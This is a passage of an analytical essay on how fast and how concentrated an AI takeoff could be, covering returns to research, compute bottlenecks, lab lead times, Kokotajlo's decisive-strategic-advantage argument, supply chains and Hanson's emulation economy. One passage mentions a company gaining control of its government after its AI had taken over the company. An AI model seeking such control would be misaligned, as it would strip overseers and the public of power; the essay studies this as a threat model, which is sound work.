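Here $C$ is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so $CA$ is the size of the AI workforce, and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and is lower when parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

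With no penalty for parallel research ($\lambda = 1$), each doubling of efficiency needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}/2$ times as long as the last. When $r$ is 1, the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. Doublings get faster when $r$ is above 1 and slower when it is below 1, and a parallel penalty makes both changes more gradual. At an $r$ of 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last without a penalty, and 0.94 times as long if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

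Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 1.2 as their central value and consider a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies the formula to those values and to 1, the dividing line. The last two columns again assume that the whole takeoff lasts 16 doublings, an invented figure.

| $r$ | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | 16 doublings if the first takes 3 months | 16 doublings if the first takes 1 month |
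|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 2.83 | 2 million years | 760,000 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 years | 16 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 23 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 8 months | 2.5 months |

The loop therefore stalls almost at once at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range and finishes within months at the top. The starting speed matters as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a baseline estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every nine months. If takeoff began at that pace with an $r$ of 1.2, the 16 doublings would take almost six years, which is too long to count as fast. For takeoff to be fast, the first doubling would have to take less than about five months, so automating research would have to roughly double the pace of progress before the acceleration begins.

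All of these paths are smooth because the equation contains no sudden jump. Anyone with access to the lab's data can see the acceleration from early on.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's figures, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an $r$ of 1.07.

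Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. One is from Eth and Davidson (2025), who argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the loop could sustain itself. Another is from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who studied computer chess. Two more are from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Estimate | Central $r$ | Range | Evidence |
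|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

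Most of the central values are above 1, but only the ranges from Eth and Davidson and from Ho and Whitfill (for language models) exclude values below 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments would now be the best way to improve them.

The largest uncertainty is how fast software has improved. Tadepalli pools four measurements, and dividing each by the same growth in research staff gives very different values of $r$. The falling price of running open models implies an $r$ of about 1.4, the falling cost of training language models about 1.15, and computer vision about 1.07. The fourth measurement, from researchers who retrained old systems with and without particular innovations, implies only 0.1. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes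 that help more as training runs get bigger, and only the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale.

This is a serious problem for an explosion on fixed chips, because the lab can't make its training runs much bigger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same possibility and also suggests that most software progress may come from better training data. But Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses of the explosion used overly conservative estimates, so corrections could raise or lower $r$.

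### How fast and how large

Davidson and Houlden put these uncertainties into a simulation. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. These are years of progress at recent rates from chips and software together, although in the explosion software has to provide all of it.

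These are guesses, and the size of the explosion depends heavily on how far software can improve before it hits a limit. To estimate that limit, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then had others review the answers. One of the two conceded in the comments that the uncertainty is "way bigger" than in their simulation, and that a wider range would raise the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions.

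Their central case is less dramatic than many stories about intelligence explosions. If an AI can already do nearly all AI research, three years of progress might take it well beyond the best humans in many fields, but perhaps not far beyond them in nearly all cognitive work. A smooth, fast explosion therefore requires either progress towards the upper end of their estimates or a fairly small gap in capability to close.

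### Experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More thinking can make up for fewer experiments if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcer input eventually limits progress if it is below 1. One version of the standard formula in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses an elasticity of about 0.83. It implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only by a factor of about 30.

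A 30-fold cap still leaves room for a lot of progress. Suppose the lab reaches the cap immediately, so efficiency first doubles in nine days instead of nine months. Research effort can't grow any further, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so at an $r$ of 1.2 each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the last. The lab gets about six doublings in the first year, which would have taken four and a half years at the old pace, and only two more in the following two years. The bottleneck therefore makes progress slow down after the initial jump, and whether that jump counts as a takeoff depends on how much improvement AI still needed.

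Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If labs responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two inputs are substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

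But frontier models were also getting bigger, so each realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of nearly frontier size instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

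The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt the simplest bottleneck formula. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of researchers to computing power has varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the version of the formula that uses raw computing power, but less so against the version that uses near-frontier experiments.

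Much therefore depends on whether AI researchers can learn more from small experiments. If a lab can predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill at prediction as fixed. Superhuman researchers might well improve it, which would ease the bottleneck without new chips, though presumably some ideas would still fail only at full scale.

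### Training time

Even with plenty of experiments, a lab needs time to turn its ideas into a new model. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where the modeled curve goes to infinity at a particular date, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation improves by more than the last, but it never reaches an asymptote. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when nobody can shorten the loop any further.

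In the example with an $r$ of 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, the sixteenth doubling takes only about 16 days. A lab whose training runs last three months can't complete the full loop that quickly. It could keep up for a while with improvements that don't need a new model, such as more efficient ways to run the existing one. Otherwise it would either fall behind this pace or release its progress in larger batches.

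Larger batches also make progress less smooth. In the last three months of that path, efficiency doubles about four and a half times, which would have taken nearly three and a half years at the old pace of one doubling every nine months. If a single model delivered all of that gain, it would feel like a jump to its users. But the gain would still be well short of the ten years' worth of progress that defines a jumpy takeoff here, and anyone who extended the accelerating trend would have predicted it.

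### From cheaper AI to better AI

Another objection is that the standard equation describes efficiency, and more efficient AI gives the lab more researchers but not necessarily better ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

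Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, while improving capability alone means the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

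Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has recently doubled about every 131 days. Given an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from bigger training runs, Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). These returns need to be above 1, as do the returns on efficiency.

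Across 200,000 simulations with different inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

That finding is especially relevant to takeoff as defined here, which begins when AI can do nearly all AI research and most of the capability problem has therefore been solved. The remaining human tasks can still limit research, depending on how well researchers can work around them. If people still had to do 10% of tasks, Tadepalli's baseline would cap research at about 370 times what the human staff could do alone. The cap would be only 10 times if more work on other tasks couldn't compensate at all.

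The model also has important gaps. It leaves out experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for the most worrying bottleneck. It treats AI that chooses research directions much better than any human as merely more efficient, and AI in the model never reaches full automation.

Ord regards such models as describing a "labour explosion", and therefore as something of a lower bound, because the AI workforce could also spend its time making AI more intelligent. A labour explosion could lead fairly directly to an intelligence explosion, since more efficient training lets the lab train a more capable model on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu note that if intelligence keeps rising with effective training compute, an explosion in efficiency brings one in intelligence too. This argument may fail, however, because improvements that reduce the compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed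 to train one.

*Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists data, training, experiments and the computing power needed to run AI as possible reasons for an acceleration to fizzle out. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A smooth, fast takeoff is therefore a serious possibility, but the models don't show that it is the default.

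### Lead time and capability ratio

Suppose two labs go through the same explosion, one six months after the other, and neither learns anything from its rival. The lead time stays at six months while the capability ratio grows. The ratio is

$$2^{\text{lead time}/\text{doubling time}}$$

which gives the earlier figures of 1.4 and 64 for a six-month lead. While the doubling time is changing, the exponent is the number of doublings the leader has completed during the period that separates the two labs.

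Whether the takeoff is local also depends on the leader's share of the world's chips. If the leader has a share $s$ of the computing power for frontier AI and everyone else is equally far behind, it has more effective compute than the rest combined when

$$2^{\text{lead time}/\text{doubling time}} > \frac{1-s}{s}$$

A lab with 20% of the computing power needs to be four times as efficient as its rivals. A six-month lead is enough if efficiency doubles every three months. A lab with 5% needs to be 19 times as efficient, so with the same lead, efficiency would have to double about every six weeks.

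Fixed lead times explain why some people in the industry expect an early advantage to last. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The calculation holds only if followers learn nothing from the leader and neither side learns from anyone else.

### Kokotajlo's argument and retraction

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) addresses a common argument against this combination. The argument is that if progress is continuous and many projects share it, one project can overtake the rest only if it was already innovating faster than all the others combined, which seems implausible.

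Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued from military history that a 30-year technological lead during industrialisation would have been enough to conquer the world. If takeoff is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months should be. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

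In a toy model, a project could get ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them, and it can use only public ideas and its own hoard. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 50, and each of 19 rivals has hoarded 10. Together the rivals have hoarded 190 ideas, far more than the leader. But the leader can use 1,050 ideas and each rival only 1,010, so the leader works fastest and its hoard grows faster than any rival's.

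In the scenario Kokotajlo described, the leading companies "go quiet" early in takeoff. They keep using public research but stop contributing to it, and fund themselves with investment or government money. The leader starts a year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales cut this lead to six months, but by then that equals 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When all progress is private, the labs are like two identical cars accelerating up the same motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. When 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also speeds up the follower, the leader's lead in ideas grows only a little, and the follower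 makes it up in much less time.

Suppose the leader is 90 ideas ahead and the follower gains 30 ideas a year, so the follower is three years behind. Public research then speeds everyone up tenfold, while the leader extends its lead to 120 ideas. The follower now gains 300 ideas a year, so it is less than five months behind.

To extend the equal-curves case to intermediate cases, suppose a share $h$ of each lab's progress comes from its own secret work and the rest from public ideas that reach both labs at the same time. If progress speeds up by a factor of $k$, the leader's lead, measured in doublings, grows by a factor of about $k^h$, and its lead time shrinks by a factor of about $k^{1-h}$. In the table, the lead starts at six months and the doubling time at twelve months, and progress then speeds up to one doubling a month.

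| Share of progress from the lab's own secret work | Capability ratio afterwards | Lead time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4 | 0.5 months |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.6 months |
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.1 months |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.7 months |
| 90% | 26 | 4.7 months |
| 100% | 64 | 6 months |

Kokotajlo's correction is therefore right about time, but a shorter lead in time doesn't reduce the leader's lead in capability. One commenter suggested that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. Public research stops the capability ratio from exploding. In the 10% case, the leader ends up about 1.6 times as capable as its rival, so it would need nearly 40% of the world's computing power to surpass everyone else combined.

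Kokotajlo still thought a local outcome was possible if research was unevenly distributed. He thought a corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. This can fit the arithmetic if the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing. Over a takeoff of 16 doublings, the leader would get all 16 and the rivals only 70% of them, leaving the leader about 28 times as capable. But the rivals would have to keep publishing and fail to rediscover what the leader was hiding.

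Kokotajlo also reported being surprised that Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo had in mind a company that gained control of its own government through lobbying and other kinds of influence, probably after its AI had taken over the company. This would require a smaller lead than defeating a country in a war.

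### What keeps the lead in one lab

Secrecy has to cover most of the ideas that drive progress. If only the last few are secret, the lab is near the top of the table, where faster progress barely raises the capability ratio. The lab also has to protect the model itself, because a thief who copies it gets the benefit of every idea at once and needs only enough chips to run it.

Recent experience suggests that secrets last for months. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told American officials that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors before it released its first reasoning model. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, caught up five months later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Chinese and Japanese developers have closed in on American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected. A five-month lead would make the leader about three times as capable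 as its competitors if capabilities doubled every three months, and 32 times as capable if they doubled every month.

Secrets may also be worth more during a takeoff. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because companies would still consist of people using much the same networks. If AI progress speeds up tenfold and leaks don't, the leader makes far more progress between leaks. After the retraction, he still thought this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of public research. The leader would also benefit if all the major labs stopped publishing, because each would then depend mostly on its own work and lead times would stop shrinking.

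The leader also needs enough chips to keep its place. In the growth equation, twice the computing power halves every doubling time if there is no penalty for parallel research. On the path that takes 23 months, a follower with twice the leader's chips would need less than 12, so it would finish first unless the leader had started almost a year earlier. Experiment bottlenecks would make this problem worse, because clever software couldn't easily make up for running fewer experiments.

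A lab that keeps its best models internal prevents rivals from using them for their own research or training on their answers, but it also gives up revenue. Kokotajlo thought investors would tolerate this, and pointed out that DeepMind was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. That comparison is much weaker in a booming economy, where labs that sell their best AI could quickly earn enough to outspend one that doesn't.

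A software explosion makes the problem easier, because the lab already has the chips it needs and may have to hold out for only a year or two. In the meantime, it could keep selling older models, or sell finished work without giving customers access to the AI that did it. Serving customers would still use chips that the lab needs for its own research. A state programme could avoid much of this by paying for its research with taxes, which would grow with the rest of the economy even if the programme sold nothing.

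## Smooth, fast growth spread across the world

A fast takeoff stays global only if something keeps many projects close in capability as progress accelerates. Open research might be enough if most progress comes from it, but labs can stop publishing at any time. The smooth, fast, global scenario is more robust if no project can grow quickly alone.

Two scenarios might produce smooth, fast growth spread across the world. In a full-stack explosion, AI progress needs chips, machines and factories that belong to many owners. In the emulation economy that Robin Hanson has written about since the 1990s, growth comes from huge numbers of copied workers who trade with one another.

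### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI can speed up its own development. AI can improve software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else that isn't computing power. It can improve chip technology by taking over research at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (manufacturing) and ASML (manufacturing equipment). And AI-controlled robots can increase chip production by mining the materials and by building and running more factories.

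| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new frontier model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and print new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

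Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order shown. AI labs can watch their own researchers at work and generate the data needed to automate that work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in other companies, and because many of the experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

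Adding one loop at a time gives three types of explosion. A software explosion needs only better software, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

| Explosion | Chance that it accelerates | Room to grow | Who controls it | Countries most involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 40 doublings | Owners of existing chips and algorithms | United States |
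| AI-technology | 75% | 60 doublings | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Full-stack | 90% | 76 doublings | The same owners, chip suppliers and much of heavy industry | United States and allies, China, Gulf states, many others |

As before, a loop accelerates if its $r$ is above 1. In chip technology, each past doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. Forethought expects a lower figure when only the thinking doubles, but probably still above 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so $r$ is roughly 1 without new ideas, and even slight improvements in robot design make the loop accelerate. Scarce raw materials could lower $r$, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

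Forethought calls these percentages very rough, and they leave out regulation and war. They also imply that the loops tend to be strong or weak together. If their strengths were independent, the chance that software or chip technology would accelerate on its own would already be about 83%, higher than the 75% Forethought gives for the two combined.

### Why a longer loop starts slowly

A 90% chance of acceleration doesn't imply a 90% chance of a fast takeoff, because a process can accelerate for years before it becomes fast. The longer loops also have a minimum duration that even clever researchers may find hard to shorten.

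Ord uses a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show how much this matters. In the model, AI researchers run on computers whose speed doubles in two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, the times would add up to four years, and computing speed would then become infinite. But if designing, printing and installing a new generation of chips always takes at least six months, there are only four doublings in the first four years, and 16 doublings take ten years. Progress could be faster if each generation brought more than one doubling.

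Such delays are a reason to be careful with the simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The simulation has two kinds of feedback. Advances in one area of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated elsewhere, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. If Ord is right, real growth would fall below the simulated curve once the feedback loops stopped getting shorter. Six years is also too long to count as fast here, although capabilities could far exceed human level well before the singularity.

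Physical industry has even longer delays than chip research. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could grow. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could staff them, the economy could put most of its output into expansion and double about once a year with 2017 technology. Even with construction time included, it would double in well under two years.

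But those figures are for an economy that has already automated. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them, so the first doubling would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Chips are a small part of total output, so their production could grow faster than the economy for a while. Even so, a takeoff that required the power supply to double would take more than three years.

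### Gradual, bumpy and rapid explosions

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible. The earlier hypothetical takeoff of 16 doublings of effective compute can illustrate roughly how long each would last. Forethought estimates that the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 are about ten doublings apart, so 16 doublings would be a little more than one and a half times that gap.

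In the gradual scenario, advances in software and chip technology are not enough for acceleration, so AI has to automate chip production as well. The full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, when effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, and later becomes extremely fast. At the starting pace, 16 doublings would take almost five years. Fitting them into three years would require each doubling to be about 7% shorter than the last, right from the start. That is possible, but the factories meant to provide the acceleration would take years to build. The gradual scenario is therefore smooth and probably global, but it is likely to fall in the unlabelled gap between fast and slow.

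The bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows after about ten doublings. AI-technology or full-stack explosions follow, slowly at first. If the software stage took less than a year and progress then returned to its recent pace, the remaining six doublings would take just under two years, so the whole takeoff could be fast.

It could also become more global as it went on. A six-month lead that made a lab 64 times as capable as its follower during monthly doublings would make it only about three times as capable once doublings slowed to one every three and a half months or so. The plateau therefore lets followers catch up in capability even if they never catch up in time. (The danger is what the leader might do during the months when it was 64 times as capable.)

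In the rapid scenario, software provides at least 20 doublings within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in chip design and construction. If takeoff is measured as 16 doublings, it would be over before anyone had built a new factory, so wide ownership of mines and chip plants couldn't make it global. For takeoff to be global, many labs would have to go through the software explosion together.

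A takeoff that needs more of the supply chain is more likely to be global, but also slower. Of Forethought's scenarios, the bumpy one seems most likely to end up both fast and global, though its first months could still be local.

### Who owns the supply chain

Forethought concludes that a full-stack explosion would distribute power most broadly, because it would involve so many countries and companies. But a supplier can have power without being able to develop frontier AI. Suppose one lab in California relied on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Chilean copper and Gulf electricity. The suppliers could bargain over money and policy, and any of them might be able to halt progress, but only the lab would have the best AI. That takeoff is local by the definition used here. It would be global only if the suppliers also sold to competing labs or built their own.

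They would have good reason to do so, because a chipmaker with only one customer is in a weak position, and a government that controls an essential input could demand access to the best models in return. Governments could also limit the spread of AI, for example by forbidding chip exports to a rival country.

One country might instead own most of the chain. China is an obvious candidate if heavy industry drives the explosion. Forethought thinks that countries with strong industry and permissive regulation would play a larger part in a full-stack explosion, and that authoritarian governments might be able to keep savings rates higher. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian government could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to AGI. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson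 considers whether a single country could produce most of the world's output.

Binder expects an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, since mining is only about 1% of output and many countries have enough raw materials. This helps latecomers join in, but it also means a leader may not need other countries. With output doubling every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival.

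A country depends on its suppliers for as long as it would take to replace them. Suppose a country could copy every missing part of the supply chain in five years with AI's help. It would need its suppliers throughout a two-year takeoff, but could be self-sufficient before the halfway point of a twelve-year one. So the supply chain is better protection against a local outcome when takeoff is fast, provided that the takeoff needs new chips, which a software explosion on existing chips doesn't.

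The present distribution of chip production also may not last until takeoff. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend ensuring that data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries. They treat wide distribution as something that depends on what governments do.

### The emulation economy

An emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then simulate how each part responds to its inputs. The emulation should behave as the original person would. Hanson's *The Age of Em* starts from the fact that such a worker is cheap to copy. An employer could train one emulation to do a job and then make a million copies of it.

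In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives three reasons why emulated workers would speed up growth. Copying a worker is much quicker than raising and educating one. Computers get cheaper much faster than the economy grows, and workers would too once they ran on computers. People would also use and develop computers more, so computers would improve faster. Hanson supposes that the original emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

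Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the argument into a standard growth model. In simplified notation, steady growth is

$$g = \frac{a + s_L n + s_M c}{1 - s_K - s_M}$$

where $a$ is the growth rate of general technology, $n$ is the growth rate of the human population and $c$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. The terms $s_L$, $s_M$ and $s_K$ measure how much labour, computers and all other capital contribute to output.

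Hanson sets these contributions at 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. The formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years.

When machines can do any job, labour's 0.25 moves from $s_L$ to $s_M$. A workforce that had been growing at 1.5% a year is mostly replaced by machines that get cheaper by almost 35% a year. The denominator also falls from 0.48 to 0.23, because the economy can now manufacture nearly everything it needs to grow. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the doubling time falls to 18 months.

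The result is sensitive to the inputs. If each contribution is 20% larger, the economy doubles in under six months. If some jobs remain exclusively human, so that human labour still contributes 0.05, it doubles in 27 months. Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, cutting human labour's contribution slightly, from 0.25 to 0.241, shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates continually instead of staying steady.

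None of these figures is as short as the few weeks mentioned in *The Age of Em*. The support for that number is mainly historical. According to Hanson's essay in IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers, while industrial economies double about every 15 years. The growth rate therefore rose about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. Hanson suggests that a similar transition would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of three weeks to three months.

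Two transitions are very little evidence for a third. A critic at Econlib (2016), an economics site, called monthly doubling an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. The case for a doubling time of about a year is much better. Hanson's model gives roughly that figure using prices and the contributions of labour and capital, and Binder gets it from the physical inputs of hundreds of industries. But Hanson's model assumes that new machines are available as soon as someone pays for them. To double every month, an economy would have to build power stations and chip factories far faster than anyone does now.

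A fast-growing economy also differs from a takeoff. Hanson's growth forecast doesn't require anyone to become smarter than people are now, while a takeoff ends only when AI is far beyond human level. In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson imagines that emulations arrive when the world is still ten economic doublings away from human-level AI of the ordinary kind. Those doublings would take 150 years at today's pace. If the economy doubled every month, they would take ten months, although fast emulations might experience that as ten centuries or more. Going from there to far beyond human level would presumably take more doublings, but at that rate 26 more would fit before the takeoff reached three years.

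### Why one firm might not keep the growth

A company with the world's best emulated engineer would gain little by putting a million copies to work in its own offices, because other workers have to build, transport and sell what the engineers design. In Hanson's model, each job done well makes the other jobs more valuable, so the company would do better to rent out the copies and buy what it needs. Its customers would then grow too, as would the landlords, chipmakers and power companies that supply what every emulation needs.

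Hanson also thinks that most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things, not from research labs. If so, an isolated firm would miss most of the innovation in a growing economy. Growth could also spread through investment, since anyone with savings could fund new copies and take a share of their wages.

This is a plausible account of a competitive market, but Hanson assumes competition in his growth model, so the model isn't evidence that competition would survive. He also expects employers to train a few workers intensively, copy the very best and guard them against piracy. That could leave each occupation with only a few suppliers.

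The economy might also be concentrated geographically. Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) predicts that most activity will be in a few dense cities. Thousands of firms could own the emulations while only two or three governments could tax them or switch them off.

Hanson's argument is also much stronger if competitors have emulations of their own within a month or two. If one company had the only emulations for a year while its output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold. It probably couldn't buy enough chips and electricity for that, and its suppliers would profit greatly from the attempt.

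### Shulman's clans

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that emulations would tend to form large groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The members would usually be copies of the same person. Unlike selfish emulations, which would resist deletion, they would accept it if another copy could carry on the work.

This willingness would let a clan save one of its members at the most alert moment of the day, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times over. The clan could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and start the next round from the most successful one. To keep its members loyal, it could test a saved copy thoroughly and replace working copies before their values had time to drift.

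In a crowded market, even small advantages might be decisive. Owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of its hardware, and a slightly more productive clan could then outbid the others for computers. If a clan with 1% of the market doubled every four weeks while everyone else doubled every five, it would have about 6% of the market after one year, 27% after two, and 69% after three.

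Shulman expects similar pressure between countries. If economies double every few weeks, a country that allows clans could quickly gain economic and military superiority over one that bans them. It might also be more willing to fight, because a clan that lost 90% of its members in a war would be little worse off than after its routine deletions, as long as it could capture the hardware to run new copies.

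Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of coordination without requiring shared values. An emulation could even agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Shared values are also hard to maintain. Copies that spend a long time on different tasks become good at different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that kept returning to the same saved copy would lose much of that specialised skill. Hanson notes that families and teams often share values but nations rarely do, and concludes that clans might be somewhat larger than today's organisations but never cover the world.

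Hanson's reply is strong against the idea that emulations would naturally merge into one worldwide clan, but weaker against a clan that grows faster than everyone else. Such a clan could preserve much of the specialisation by keeping a separate saved copy for each trade. In the worked example, a clan with an advantage of only one week in five took over most of the market in three years. Competitors could prevent this by copying the clan's training methods, so the outcome again depends on how long secrets last. The clan's workers would probably be unusually good at keeping secrets, because they are loyal and are deleted after each task.

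However, a million copies of one person don't necessarily form one project. If competing firms employ the copies and each copy serves its employer, the takeoff is still global. A takeoff that stayed global to the end could still lead to a single world authority. Shulman describes how rival clans could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams, whose members would regularly revert to a saved state so they couldn't carry secrets home.

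### Would emulation count as a jump?

Brain emulation is hard to classify as smooth because, as Martin and Eth observed, an almost finished emulation may have almost none of the brain's abilities. One last improvement could then make it as capable as a person.

Hanson's essay compares jobs to a landscape, with the ones that people do best on the highest ground, and machines to a rising sea. Normally the sea covers a little more land each year. But an emulation has roughly a human's relative strengths at most tasks, so for emulations much of the landscape is a wide plateau, and a small rise floods nearly all of it. Hanson's growth paper has one model in which machines suddenly become able to take any job and another in which they take over one type of job at a time. The gradual model is more realistic for ordinary automation, but emulation looks much more like the sudden one.

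A sudden jump in capability could still affect the economy gradually if the earliest emulations cost more to run than a person's wages. Employers would then use very few of them, and the number in use would grow only as computers became cheaper.

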